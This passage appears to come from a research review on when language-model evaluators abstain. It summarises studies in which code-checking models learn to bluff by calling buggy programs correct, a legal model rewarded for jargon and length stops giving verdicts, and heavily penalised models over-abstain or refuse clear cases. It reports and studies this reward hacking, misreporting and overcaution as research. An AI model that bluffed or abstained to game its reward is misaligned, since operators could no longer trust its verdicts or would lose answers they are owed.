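All these responses require a system that abstains when it should, and training can change how often it does. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading language models of 2024 and 2025 that a right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost a stated number of points. As the penalty rose from 1 to 100, the confidence needed to justify an answer rose from 50% to 99%. The models still hardly ever abstained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. None of them abstained on any of 1,273 medical exam questions, although 6% to 36% of their answers were wrong. In one case, a model concluded that "I don't know" was the safest reply and then gave a wrong answer.

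The models did respond somewhat to the penalty on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% with no stated penalty to 21% at a penalty of 100. Newer models may respond differently.

Training seems to reduce a model's tendency to abstain more than it reduces the information needed to decide when to abstain. Plaut and collaborators tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. In models adapted for chat, the probability of the chosen answer was a poor estimate of the chance that it was right, but right answers still tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones. This difference was clearer in more capable models. A designer could therefore use labelled data to set a probability threshold below which the evaluator abstains, instead of relying on the model to abstain on its own.

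Training with penalties for wrong answers can restore abstention. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles with penalties from 0 to 20. With no penalty, it answered everything and got about 15% wrong. With penalties of 1 to 5, under 2% of its responses were wrong, and it abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. At a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

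The same study tried asking again whenever the model abstained. For the model trained with a penalty of 1, up to 64 attempts raised the share of puzzles it got right from 77.5% to 92.5% and cut abstentions from 19.5% to 0.5%. Wrong or unusable answers grew from 3% to 7%. About one in five of the answers gained by asking again was wrong or unusable, compared with about one in 27 of the first answers. For a planner's evaluator, this is a reason not to respond to an abstention by asking again.

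Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out where a penalty tips a model into abstaining. If a model is right with probability $p$ when it answers, a wrong answer costs $\lambda$, and abstaining earns nothing, answering pays on average as long as

$$p-(1-p)\lambda>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \lambda<\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Their model, with 1.5 billion parameters, answered 70.1% of grade-school math problems correctly, which gives a tipping point of 2.34. They trained it for 100 steps with penalties above and below that value.

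| Penalty | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Share of test problems on which the model abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | About 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | At least 99% (two runs) |

At a penalty of 2.9, the model kept answering because training raised its accuracy above 75% within 40 steps. At a penalty of 9.4, it abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. It had learned to abstain regardless of the problem. More training can sometimes reverse this. At a penalty of 10, Mohamadi and colleagues' model abstained on 97% of easy puzzles after about 80 steps but only 10% after 300. But this recovery requires the model to still give some answers that training can reinforce, and Bottman and Oblomkov's model had stopped giving any during training.

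Bottman and Oblomkov also studied bluffing in models that check programs. A model could call a program correct for a guaranteed reward of $b$, or call it buggy and supply an input to make it fail, for a reward of $r$ if the input worked. Calling a buggy program correct is a bluff. If the model finds a working input with probability $p$, honesty has the higher expected reward when $pr$ exceeds $b$. Two small code models learned to bluff almost always when $pr$ was at most $0.95b$, and stayed mostly honest when it was $2b$. At $3b$, they made the opposite error and called about half of the correct programs buggy. An evaluator trained with too large a reward for finding faults could similarly learn to refuse clear cases.

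A model can also stop giving verdicts for reasons other than doubt. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length, but not for being right. The share of responses that gave a usable answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. They argue that being noncommittal is the best strategy under any such score that doesn't penalize it.

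The model may have left out verdicts because it ran out of room, rather than because it came to prefer vagueness. Responses had a limit of 256 tokens (word fragments), the answer had to come at the end, and the reward for length pushed responses up to that limit. Sahoo and Shenk couldn't separate the two explanations. Under either explanation, a missing verdict from this model is almost no evidence of whether the legal question was hard. Operators who treated each missing verdict as an honest "I don't know" would send nearly nine in ten questions to human reviewers, including many that the model could have answered before training.
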